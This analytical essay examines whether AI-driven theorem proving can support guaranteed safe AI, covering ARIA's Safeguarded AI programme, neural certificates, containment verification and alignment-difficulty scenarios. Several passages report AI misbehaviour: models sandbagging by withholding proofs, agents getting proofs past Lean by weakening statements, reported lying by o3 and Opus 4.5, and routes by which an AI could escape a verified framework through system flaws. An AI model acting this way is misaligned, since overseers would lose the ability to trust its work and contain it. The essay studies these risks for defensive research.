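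Better provers can make the checks easy. They help less with choosing the contracts, and the xv6 agents were poor at the similar task of deciding what each part of a kernel should guarantee. The practical software is also less developed than the mathematics. Capucci and Myers cover systems that move in steps, involve chance or change continuously, but leave practical software to future work.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

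A typical proof about a neural network bounds the network's output for every input in a given set. For example, a tiny network might have one input x, two hidden units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output a + b. If x is between −1 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but loose. The output never exceeds 1, because a and b are never both positive.

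To find the exact limit, a verifier can treat positive and negative x separately. In larger networks of this type, each hidden unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. With 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good solvers can rule out most patterns without examining each one, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Verifiers can save time by using looser bounds, but these tend to get looser with each layer.

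Most of this work has concerned local robustness, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Such a proof might show that small changes to the pixels of one photograph can't change the label the network gives it, but it provides no guarantee about other photographs.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly don't expect to verify large models, for example by proving that a language model behaves safely on every input. When Hatfield-Dodds said that model weights were "completely intractable to reason about", Ammann largely agreed. She wrote that these approaches don't seek guarantees about large AI models, though a world model might contain small networks. Omohundro thought that the methods for bounding simple networks were unlikely to be practical for transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

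### Shorter proofs through understanding

Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee about a transformer's performance across all its inputs. They used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. They studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and, by the dimensions given in the paper, 8,320 weights.

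The networks had learned a simple method: give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copy whichever received the most. Each proof pairs a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights with a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

| How the proof works | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
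|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's three internal paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how the network finds the largest number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement based on which quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses about four million times less computation than the first, but guarantees less. It considers only inputs with at most three different numbers, because the network's structure ensures that if it succeeds on these, it succeeds on the rest. The shortest proofs require the most knowledge of the network, and some of them guaranteed almost nothing because they used too little. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found that guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that matched the simplified account more closely.

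Understanding a network is useful because a proof must cover the worst case for any part left unexplained. Suppose 100 errors of 0.01 each can be positive or negative. If they vary independently, their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine must allow for a total of 1. The gap can widen as errors pass through a network. In one part of the tiny transformer, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting guarantee was useless.

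Better theorem proving only partly eases this problem. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and AI could try far more and help work out how a network functions. But a better prover can't find a short proof if none exists, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't accumulate. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantees that make proofs attractive.

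Testing every input is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. High average accuracy would also be a poor safety guarantee, because a deceptive model might misbehave on only a few inputs. In the experiment, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows almost 800,000 wrong answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that at least two later papers have developed the method, and treats it mainly as a way to judge the quality of explanations of a network.

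Another option is to replace the network with ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and his team then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Better provers help directly with the proof. Tegmark called this a toy example, and the approach works only if what the network has learned fits into a readable program.

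### Certificates that are hard to find and easy to check

Small networks can also serve as part of a proof. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence proves a property of a system. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The number falls at every step, and if it falls fast enough, the system must approach the target.

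Suppose a gust pushes a drone off course. Let x be the drone's distance from its course and y the strength of the push. Every second, the controller halves the distance, the push adds y to it, and the push itself then halves:

x′ = x/2 + y  and  y′ = y/2

An obvious candidate for the certificate is x² + y², but it fails because it can rise. The function V = x² + 4y² works:

| Second | x | y | x² + y² | V = x² + 4y² |
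|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The table covers only one flight, but a line of algebra covers them all. The amount by which V falls in one second is

V − V′ = (x/2 − y)² + x²/2 + y²

Squares are never negative, so V always falls unless the drone is already on course with no push. V falls at a rate of at least a quarter of its value per second, so the drone returns to its course from any starting point. The certificate also limits the error along the way. V starts at 4 and x² can't exceed V, so the drone never strays more than 2 units. It actually strays only 1 unit, but obtaining the limit didn't require calculating its path.

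V took some trial and error to find but only one line to check. For a complicated system, nobody may be able to write such a function by hand. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis for ARIA therefore proposes neural certificates, in which developers train a network to act as the function and a small, trusted checker confirms that it works. The network can be opaque because the proof doesn't depend on how anyone found the function.

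In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues apply this method to computer hardware. To prove, for example, that a circuit eventually answers every request, they simulate random runs of the circuit and train a network to produce a number that never rises and that falls at every step in which a request is still waiting. The number can't fall for ever, so no request can wait for ever. A solver then checks the network against every possible step of the circuit, including steps that never occurred in the simulations. If it finds an exception, they train the network further.

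On 194 standard problems, with time limits of up to five hours, the method completed on average 11% more than the leading commercial tool and 60% more than ABC, an academic one. This is the best evidence here that AI can make proofs about engineered systems easier to produce without anyone having to trust the AI.

A digital circuit is a favourable case because it has finitely many states and its design is an exact world model, apart from physical faults. In its thesis, ARIA hopes to extend such certificates to cases like a power grid controlled by a neural network. The model of the grid would have to account for weather, failing equipment and changing demand. The checker would also have to reason about the controller and the certificate together in every state the model permits, so both neural networks would have to stay small enough to verify.

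## What did the UK's Safeguarded AI programme change when AI outran its plan?

The UK research agency ARIA kept the mathematical core of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme but gave up two other parts of the plan. It cancelled £18 million of specialised machine learning work because it expected general-purpose AI models to acquire the same skills. It also stopped relying on an international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only with safety guarantees, mostly for political reasons. The people who made these decisions knew the field well and had backed the approach with public money, so their reasons are useful evidence about what proofs that are easier to produce can achieve.

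### The plan of 2024

The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts. The first was to build tools, including a language for writing world models and specifications, and software for checking proofs about them. The second, machine learning, was to use the most capable AI models to help scientists describe complex systems mathematically and to train autonomous systems. ARIA planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million for this work. The third was to apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

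All three parts would contribute to a "gatekeeper", which ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job. On a power grid, for example, a gatekeeper might let an AI controller operate only with a proof that the grid would stay stable. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate the idea in one such domain by the end of the programme.

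David Dalrymple, the programme's founding director, also hoped the demonstration would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. He told Cognitive Revolution that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed international coordination, in which everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would use his method or an equivalent.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine learning

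ARIA had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple realised that he would probably reject them all. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) recounts that he mentioned this to the agency's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed. Dalrymple expected to reject the proposals because he thought many of the abilities the winning team was supposed to develop would "come online soon by default".

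He based this on a trend in AI's general ability. Each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, as had their results in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. This was only indirect evidence about formal proof. Two months earlier, the best single model had solved just 17.9% of the Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark. But his forecast was right for proofs. Within a year of the decision, general-purpose models had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and written most of the proof of the xv6 kernel.

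The evidence is thinner for the other work the team would have done. Helping scientists model a power grid or a clinical trial is a different skill from proving theorems, so cancelling this work was a bet on AI progress in general.

The £18 million went into tools. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann argues that existing proof software suits human users, not large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. The programme wants a database that can reject new theorems submitted without a proof. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database would merge the results and keep a record of dead ends. An early version, called Kolm, is on GitHub, and its developers plan to connect it to Lean.

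AI companies and universities may get ahead of this part of the plan too. Columbia's Prove2Me already does part of this work for Lean proofs. ARIA's tools have the wider purpose of giving people and AI a common language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. Public money spent on that wider purpose is probably the least likely to duplicate what others would build anyway.

### Cybersecurity first

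In early 2026, ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA had intended the original demonstration to offer a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA now considered false. Projects already under way could finish. The team on one of them had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and had built mathematical models of the processes involved.

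The programme's new priority was cybersecurity. Verified software had become more practical as AI got better at proving, and more urgent as AI got better at hacking. ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In an open letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters, 2026), Nora Ammann points out that bug-finding AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders then have to install every patch. A proof could instead rule out a whole class of bugs before anyone looked for them. This approach had a precedent in the 2010s, when expert attackers failed to break formally verified flight-control software that a US military programme had built for a helicopter.

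ARIA believes that defenders can have the advantage in what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer. The attacker needs an input that makes the software do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof shows that the software meets its specification for every input, no such input exists, provided the specification is right and the hardware behaves as modelled. The definition excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent the other 60 to 70%.

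Starting with software also postpones the physical modelling that critics considered the hardest part of guaranteed safe AI. Ammann intends to return to physical systems as the tools mature.

The £20 million call offers three to six "Blue Teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify security-critical software. An independent "Red Team" receives £2 million to £3 million to attack the software, because a proof can't reveal an attack that its specification leaves out. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attacks and one for choosing the next target. ARIA chose short cycles because it can't predict how much AI will be able to verify a few months later.

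ARIA's budget suggests that it expects teams to use far more AI for each day of human work than the xv6 project did. A team of two to four people has 60 to 120 working days in each six-week building period, while the xv6 proof took about 204. ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, several times the estimated list price of all the tokens in the xv6 project.

It is too early to judge the results. ARIA planned to inform the first successful applicants by 31 July and start their projects on 1 September. In early December, ARIA still promised on its funding page to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months". The call remains open to further Blue Teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as the next cut-off.

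The programme's main output so far is theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers on combining models of separate components, and by Mirco Giacobbe on certificates for systems that involve chance. Dalrymple expected a document of several hundred pages in September 2026 to set out the mathematics for combining different kinds of world model.

### What politics changed

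Ammann's thesis gives a separate reason for giving up on gatekeepers, which is that "timely international consensus" on them has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI that other people deploy without guarantees. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI of people who choose to use one, but a verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading example in November 2025, could protect a water company from an attacker's AI without the attacker's cooperation.

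Dalrymple is more pessimistic about coordination than the thesis. He argued strongly for international governance at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, but has since lost most of his hope for it. He cites falling political interest, the growing abilities of models that anyone can download, and China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that China had a large secret project to replace the Dutch company ASML's machines, which are needed to make advanced chips. Dalrymple thinks this project could spoil an agreement even if it fails, because China's leaders have less reason to accept a slowdown if they have good reason to think it will work, and their rivals know this.

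Better theorem proving does little about this problem. It could let AI do more useful work with guarantees, so a country would give up less by accepting restrictions. But it can't assure one government that another is keeping its promises, and it doesn't remove the military advantage of racing ahead. Dalrymple still thinks the United States and China could agree to limit misuse by offering the most capable models only to vetted organisations, because both could then keep competing.

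He could be wrong about the politics. He says a serious warning incident might change governments' minds, though he considers this unlikely. He also thinks coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was at least 50%. So his pessimism about agreement depends partly on his belief that people see AI as less dangerous than they did in 2024.

### Too late, even on the short estimate

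Dalrymple still thinks the original technique would work. He believes engineers could build containers that would hold a superintelligence for at least 20 or 30 years, and that people could safely extract answers to problems with only one solution. When he published the first version of the plan in 2022, he estimated it would take five to ten years. By his account, Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI start-up Conjecture, thought the plan hopeless and expected it to take 30 to 60 years.

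Progress since then supports Dalrymple's view on the speed of proving but doesn't settle the disagreement, because both estimates were for a whole system, including world models that scientists have audited. Even if the programme's first modelling tools arrive on schedule, scientists will still have to write and audit the models, and faster proving doesn't show how long that will take.

He now considers even his own estimate too late. He said in mid-2026 that the method "would need to have been ready now" to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. Faster AI progress shortened the time his plan needed for proving, but it also brought forward the date by which everything else had to be finished.

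### What views on alignment changed

Dalrymple stepped down as director in April 2026 to work on a new approach to alignment, and remains the programme's technical adviser. Ammann succeeded him. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January Dalrymple had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. By the middle of the year, he put the risk of catastrophe below 5%.

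Dalrymple had once worried that AI would acquire dangerous abilities without any human values, much as AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing against itself. But language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before developers train them to pursue goals. In *Dialogue* (Alfour and Dalrymple, 2026), he argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. He argues that if they go on to improve themselves, they will probably become better aligned, though he doesn't claim that they are flawless.

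This changes what he wants proofs for. He expects both well-aligned and rogue AI systems to exist. He hopes the aligned ones will use proofs to show one another that they can be trusted, and to rewrite critical software so that rogue systems can't break into it. The new plan needs many AI systems that are already aligned, whereas the original was designed to work with an untrustworthy AI.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is also fairly hopeful about alignment, but he told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Their good behaviour is weak evidence about models whose work people can no longer judge. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, 2026), a dialogue with Dalrymple under his nickname, the interviewer objects that many users say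 Opus 4.5 regularly lies, and that much of the case for optimism rests on "vibes". Dalrymple concedes that he can't pass on his main evidence, long conversations with the models, to others. Such evidence is a poor basis for a public programme to stop preparing for misaligned AI.

His new views also complicate his earlier case for the tools. In November 2025 he wanted AI companies to train models on ARIA's verification tasks, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. By mid-2026 he was urging companies to stop rewarding models through automatic checks, a practice he blamed for persistent lying by OpenAI's o3 model. He could hold both positions if only checks that a model can cheat cause the harm. But agents have already learned to get proofs past Lean by weakening the statements they prove, so a sound proof checker alone wouldn't remove his worry.

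ARIA hasn't adopted his optimism. Its call for proposals says that speed from AI "does not require trust in AI". In the thesis, Ammann adds that how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and asks whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". These statements are consistent because a kernel can reject a bad proof but can't make an AI look for a good one, and a hostile AI could pretend that it couldn't find one.

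## In which difficulty worlds could cheaper proofs help in time?

Cheaper proofs help most in easy and moderate worlds, where people can use them to secure ordinary software and to get work from AI systems that they don't trust but can contain. In hard worlds, they remove only one of several obstacles. The help may also come too late, because the same AI progress that makes proofs cheaper brings dangerous systems closer.

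### Four requirements at once

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee as what a world model, a specification and a verifier produce together. The guarantee reduces danger only if people also adopt the system that comes with it. If these four requirements are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is the product of their separate chances.

The table uses made-up numbers for two cases, a firewall and a power grid run by a powerful AI. In both, better theorem proving raises the chance of an adequate verifier from 30% to 90%.

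| | Firewall | Power grid run by a powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate specification | 80% | 20% |
| Adequate world model | 90% | 20% |
| Adoption | 50% | 30% |
| All four, if the verifier's chance is 30% | 10.8% | 0.36% |
| All four, if the verifier's chance is 90% | 32.4% | 1.08% |

The joint chance triples in both cases, but for the power grid it is still about 1%. A perfect verifier would raise it to at most 1.2%, because the other three requirements could still fail. Doubling the chance of meeting each of those three would multiply the joint chance by eight.

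In practice the requirements are not independent, because the same AI may help with several of them. It might draft specifications, look for errors in world models and adapt verified programs to the systems that companies already use. Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and each of four requirements has a 60% chance of being met if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each requirement then has a 35% chance overall, and multiplying the four chances together gives 1.5%. But the chance of meeting all four is about 6.5%, because the requirements tend to succeed or fail together.

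How much the four requirements depend on one another also varies with the difficulty of alignment. If alignment is easy, people can let a capable AI work on all four, but if it is hard, they have to keep the most capable AI away from the specification and the world model, so it can safely improve only the verifier.

### The race between proof and danger

A guarantee has to be ready before the danger it guards against. For plans that rely on contained AI and verified software, the order is roughly this:

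| What must be ready | Before |
|---|---|
| Proof checkers that withstand deliberate attack | Anyone relies on proofs from an AI that may be hostile |
| A verified container, including its hardware | Anyone runs an AI that could escape from an ordinary one |
| An audited specification and world model for a task | Anyone uses the contained AI's answers to that task |
| Verified replacements for critical software | Attackers can cheaply break the old versions |

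AI can already do much of the proof work for containers and critical software. People still have to audit specifications, test hardware and persuade companies to replace programs that seem to work.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a guarantee needs four years of proof work followed by three years of human work, and that a dangerous AI is eight years away. Faster AI progress shortens the proof work and makes the dangerous AI arrive sooner, but the human work still takes three years.

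| | Proof work | Human work | Guarantee ready after | Danger arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| AI progress twice as fast | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| AI progress twice as fast, proof free | 0 | 3 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| AI progress four times as fast, proof free | 0 | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years |

Doubling the speed of AI progress makes guaranteed safe AI a year late instead of a year early. Eliminating all proof work makes it early again, but a second doubling makes it late once more, and there is then no proof work left to cut.

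Proof starts to catch up with the dangers of AI when the effort needed to prove things falls faster than those dangers grow, or when people use existing provers instead of waiting for better ones. It also catches up where its results last. A correct proof that no input can give an attacker control of a program still holds when attackers get better, whereas someone has to keep finding and patching the flaws in an unverified program.

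In other places, cheaper proof only keeps up with the growth in code. Ammann observes in a 2026 thesis for ARIA that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that verification has fallen behind. If AI makes proof ten times cheaper but also writes ten times as much code, the same budget verifies the same share of the code.

### How fast AI progress is speeding up

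METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best public evidence on the pace. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

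*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasons for caution. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

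Theorem proving is about as well specified as a task can be, so the speed-up probably applies to it. The speed-up may not apply to defining harm or judging whether a world model is complete, and Lorica notes that the findings may not carry over to complex real-world work. Some dangerous skills are also well specified. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, so AI can learn hacking from the same kind of clear feedback it gets when proving theorems.

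Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling implies for researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her simple model, the rate at which researchers find better methods is proportional to the square root of the product of their labour and their computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, nine times the labour makes discovery only three times as fast. Overall progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on the computing power used for training. She concludes that AI may already be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's staff put the figure at about twelve.

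If she is right, AI could speed up proof work more than it speeds up progress towards dangerous AI. Most proof work needs no experiments, so ten times as much AI labour might get proofs done nearly ten times as fast while making AI itself improve only twice as fast. The gain would be smaller in practice, since the xv6 agents spent a substantial part of their time waiting for the proof checker. The extra AI labour also wouldn't speed up the human work.

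The time available for that work may be very short. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" of the current acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. ARIA expects useful world-modelling tools only at the end of 2027, and scientists would still have to build and audit the models. Dalrymple already considers his original plan too late. Cotra's extrapolation is weak evidence for a date because it relies on one company's partly secret data, but recent forecasts have underestimated the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

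The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this race in *AI for AI safety* as two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and one in which it makes AI safer. He looks for a "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to improve safety greatly but not yet able to overpower people. Theorem proving reached this sweet spot early. Today's models can verify a small operating system, and people can still check and redirect their work. How much this helps depends on what people choose to verify before the period ends.

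### An AI that could help but doesn't

A proof checker can't make an AI look for proofs. If the AI produces no proof, the developer may not know whether the statement is false or too hard to prove, or whether the AI held back.

Carlsmith considers this problem in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, where "sandbagging" means deliberately performing below one's ability. If people can't tell good work from bad, they have no good signal for training a model to do its best. His example is a misaligned model that could produce many ideas for aligning AI but holds back. Training would then reward ideas that look good to people, whether or not they work. Proofs provide a much better training signal, because developers can reward exactly the ones that pass. Even so, Carlsmith doesn't assume that such training would prevent sandbagging.

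An AI that withholds effort can't get a false statement proved, but it delays the work. A contained AI might supply proofs for profitable products but not for the systems meant to restrain AI. To detect this, developers can give the same statement to several unrelated models, or become suspicious when a strong model fails to prove something that a weaker one has proved. These comparisons are little help with problems that only the strongest model could solve, which are the main reason for using it.

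### What proofs could do in each world

| Difficulty world | Verified software | Contained AI with proved outputs | Proofs about the AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Protects against people who misuse AI | Seldom needed | Seldom needed |
| Moderate | Also protects containers and the tools for overseeing AI | Most useful here, for tasks people can specify | Very useful, but out of reach for large models |
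| Hard | Closes some routes to a rogue AI | Useful only if the container holds | Could be decisive, but nobody knows how to produce them |
| Near-impossible | Might help to enforce a ban | Useful only if the container holds | None would exist for an aligned superintelligence |

The evidence since 2024 has improved the outlook most for verified software, somewhat for contained AI, and little for proofs about the AI itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expected formal methods to apply to AI-written code and to the software that contains AI, but judged that they could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Results in mathematics and on xv6 do not change that judgement, because the difficulty with a large network is finding a useful statement about it that has a proof of manageable length.

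### Easy worlds

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that the easier alignment turns out to be, the bigger a problem misuse is by comparison. Verified software addresses part of that problem. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, about 70% of security vulnerabilities come from errors in handling memory, which proofs can rule out.

The essay predicted that AI would make verification three to ten times faster over the next few years, but described its benefit for concurrent systems as uncertain. The xv6 project has since verified a kernel that runs on eight cores, using about a sixteenth of the labour per line that seL4 took, so the outlook has improved more than the essay predicted.

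Program size may still be a barrier. The essay estimates from limited data that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. If so, even with AI making the work 100 times faster, a project of 7,500 person-years could verify only about a million lines, while Linux has about 40 million. The comparison between xv6 and seL4 can't test this estimate because the two kernels are about the same size. Programmers might avoid the steep growth by dividing a program into parts that they can verify separately.

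Smaller targets could still matter a great deal. The file-transfer library libcurl has about 149,000 lines of code and runs in billions of devices. But verified code doesn't help if nobody installs it. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, and few people use it. Developers would have to rewrite other programs to work with it instead of the popular OpenSSL. AI could do much of the rewriting, but water plant operators may still refuse to replace software that has to run without interruption.

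Some researchers think we live in a world where alignment is easy. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. But Greenblatt told the same outlet that many methods begin to fail once models are far beyond human ability. If Garriga-Alonso is right, cheaper proofs would greatly improve security but make little difference to alignment.

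### Moderate worlds

In a moderate world, an AI may have aims of its own even if it behaves well in tests, but people can contain it. Cheaper proofs add most to the safety of AI itself in this world, because developers can have an untrusted model write programs and release only those with valid proofs.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the same idea to the software around an AI agent. It verifies PocketFlow, a small framework through which a language model takes actions, such as writing files or sending data. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with no code inside that may return any action the interface allows. It defines an abstract machine that obeys the safety policy at every step, then shows that each step of the real framework matches a step of the abstract machine. The framework therefore obeys the policy too, however long it runs.

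If the policy lets an agent write files only in one folder, the proof covers every file name the agent could choose, so it holds however clever or hostile the agent is. AI wrote the specification, the model of the framework and the proof, under restrictions meant to stop the specification from merely restating the code. This is a small example of one AI making progress on two of the four requirements at once.

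The theorem assumes that the AI can affect the world only through the framework. An AI could bypass the framework by exploiting a flaw in the programming language, the operating system or the processor. Moon and Varshney point to a serious flaw in Linux that went undetected for nearly a decade. The xv6 proof suggests that people could now verify a small kernel for the framework to run on. Neither the theorem nor a verified kernel would stop the AI from writing something false or manipulative in a file it is allowed to write.

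The outlook for moderate worlds has therefore improved for tasks such as programming, where people can say precisely what they want. It has improved much less for work such as advising a government, where the danger lies in the content of the answer.

### Hard worlds

From level 8 of Martin's scale, people can't contain the most capable AI, which would make proved outputs useless.

Dalrymple disagrees about containment, which he called "the easy part" in his 2026 interview with Cognitive Revolution. He expects technology to reach the highest of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND has set out for AI models within a few years, because companies already have to protect their models from competitors and spies. He thinks the hard part is getting useful work out of a superintelligence that nobody can safely talk to.

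If he is right, prospects in hard worlds look considerably better than they did in 2024. His plan requires proofs that a design is the single best one. Before AI wrote proofs millions of lines long, one could reasonably doubt that anyone would ever prove this for a useful design. The plan also doesn't depend on the AI's motives, so it could work where training and oversight have both failed.

Making mathematics easier might also help with the theory that level 8 calls for. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments and formal methods. He hopes that a great deal of such research would help people safely automate more conceptual research.

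But proofs are only one of the plan's requirements. Nobody has yet written and audited the broad world models it needs, and the container would have to work the first time. Alignment research also includes questions that no proof can settle. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that judging whether an advanced AI is safe involves tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't test such an AI by releasing it where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how relevant the results are. An AI could prove a theorem about deception in neural networks without showing that its definition of deception covers the kind people fear.

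Cheaper proofs have probably raised the chance of success in hard worlds, but from a very low starting point. The rise would be larger if governments slowed AI development, because people would then have time to do the work that AI can't safely do for them.

### Near-impossible worlds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, says in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a much weaker standard than proof. He thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain disaster to any real chance of survival. A method that makes strong guarantees easier to produce doesn't help if people can't obtain even weak ones.

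At level 10 of Martin's scale, aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle, so no correct proof could show that one is aligned. The best remaining use of proofs would be to help stop anyone from building one, for example by verifying that chips run only approved programs. Governments would first have to agree on a ban and require such chips, and progress in AI theorem proving since 2024 has not made that easier.

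### Is the gain mostly ordinary security?

Nearly everything outside mathematics that AI has verified so far is software, and the theorems mostly rule out bugs and security holes. Banks and hospitals would want such proofs even if nobody worried about misaligned AI. ARIA has shifted its focus from gatekeepers for powerful AI to cybersecurity. A rogue AI could also do great damage without breaking into anything, by persuading people, hiring them or renting computers under a false name. On this view, cheaper proofs are an important advance in computer security, and their value for guaranteed safe AI is mostly a side effect.

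Dalrymple replies that the routes open to a rogue AI are currently mostly digital, and that computers, unlike other targets, can in principle be defended completely. Proofs could then support defences against other threats. He imagines proving that the machines in an automated factory can make only protective masks, which would not require a theorem about biology.

The factory is still an idea, so the evidence favours the narrower view for now. But much of the software that would contain a dangerous AI is the same kind that protects a hospital, and progress on one makes the other easier. The main difference is the theorem required. A hospital's software mostly needs to keep intruders out, while a container must also prevent leaks from inside, and the xv6 proof doesn't cover those leaks.
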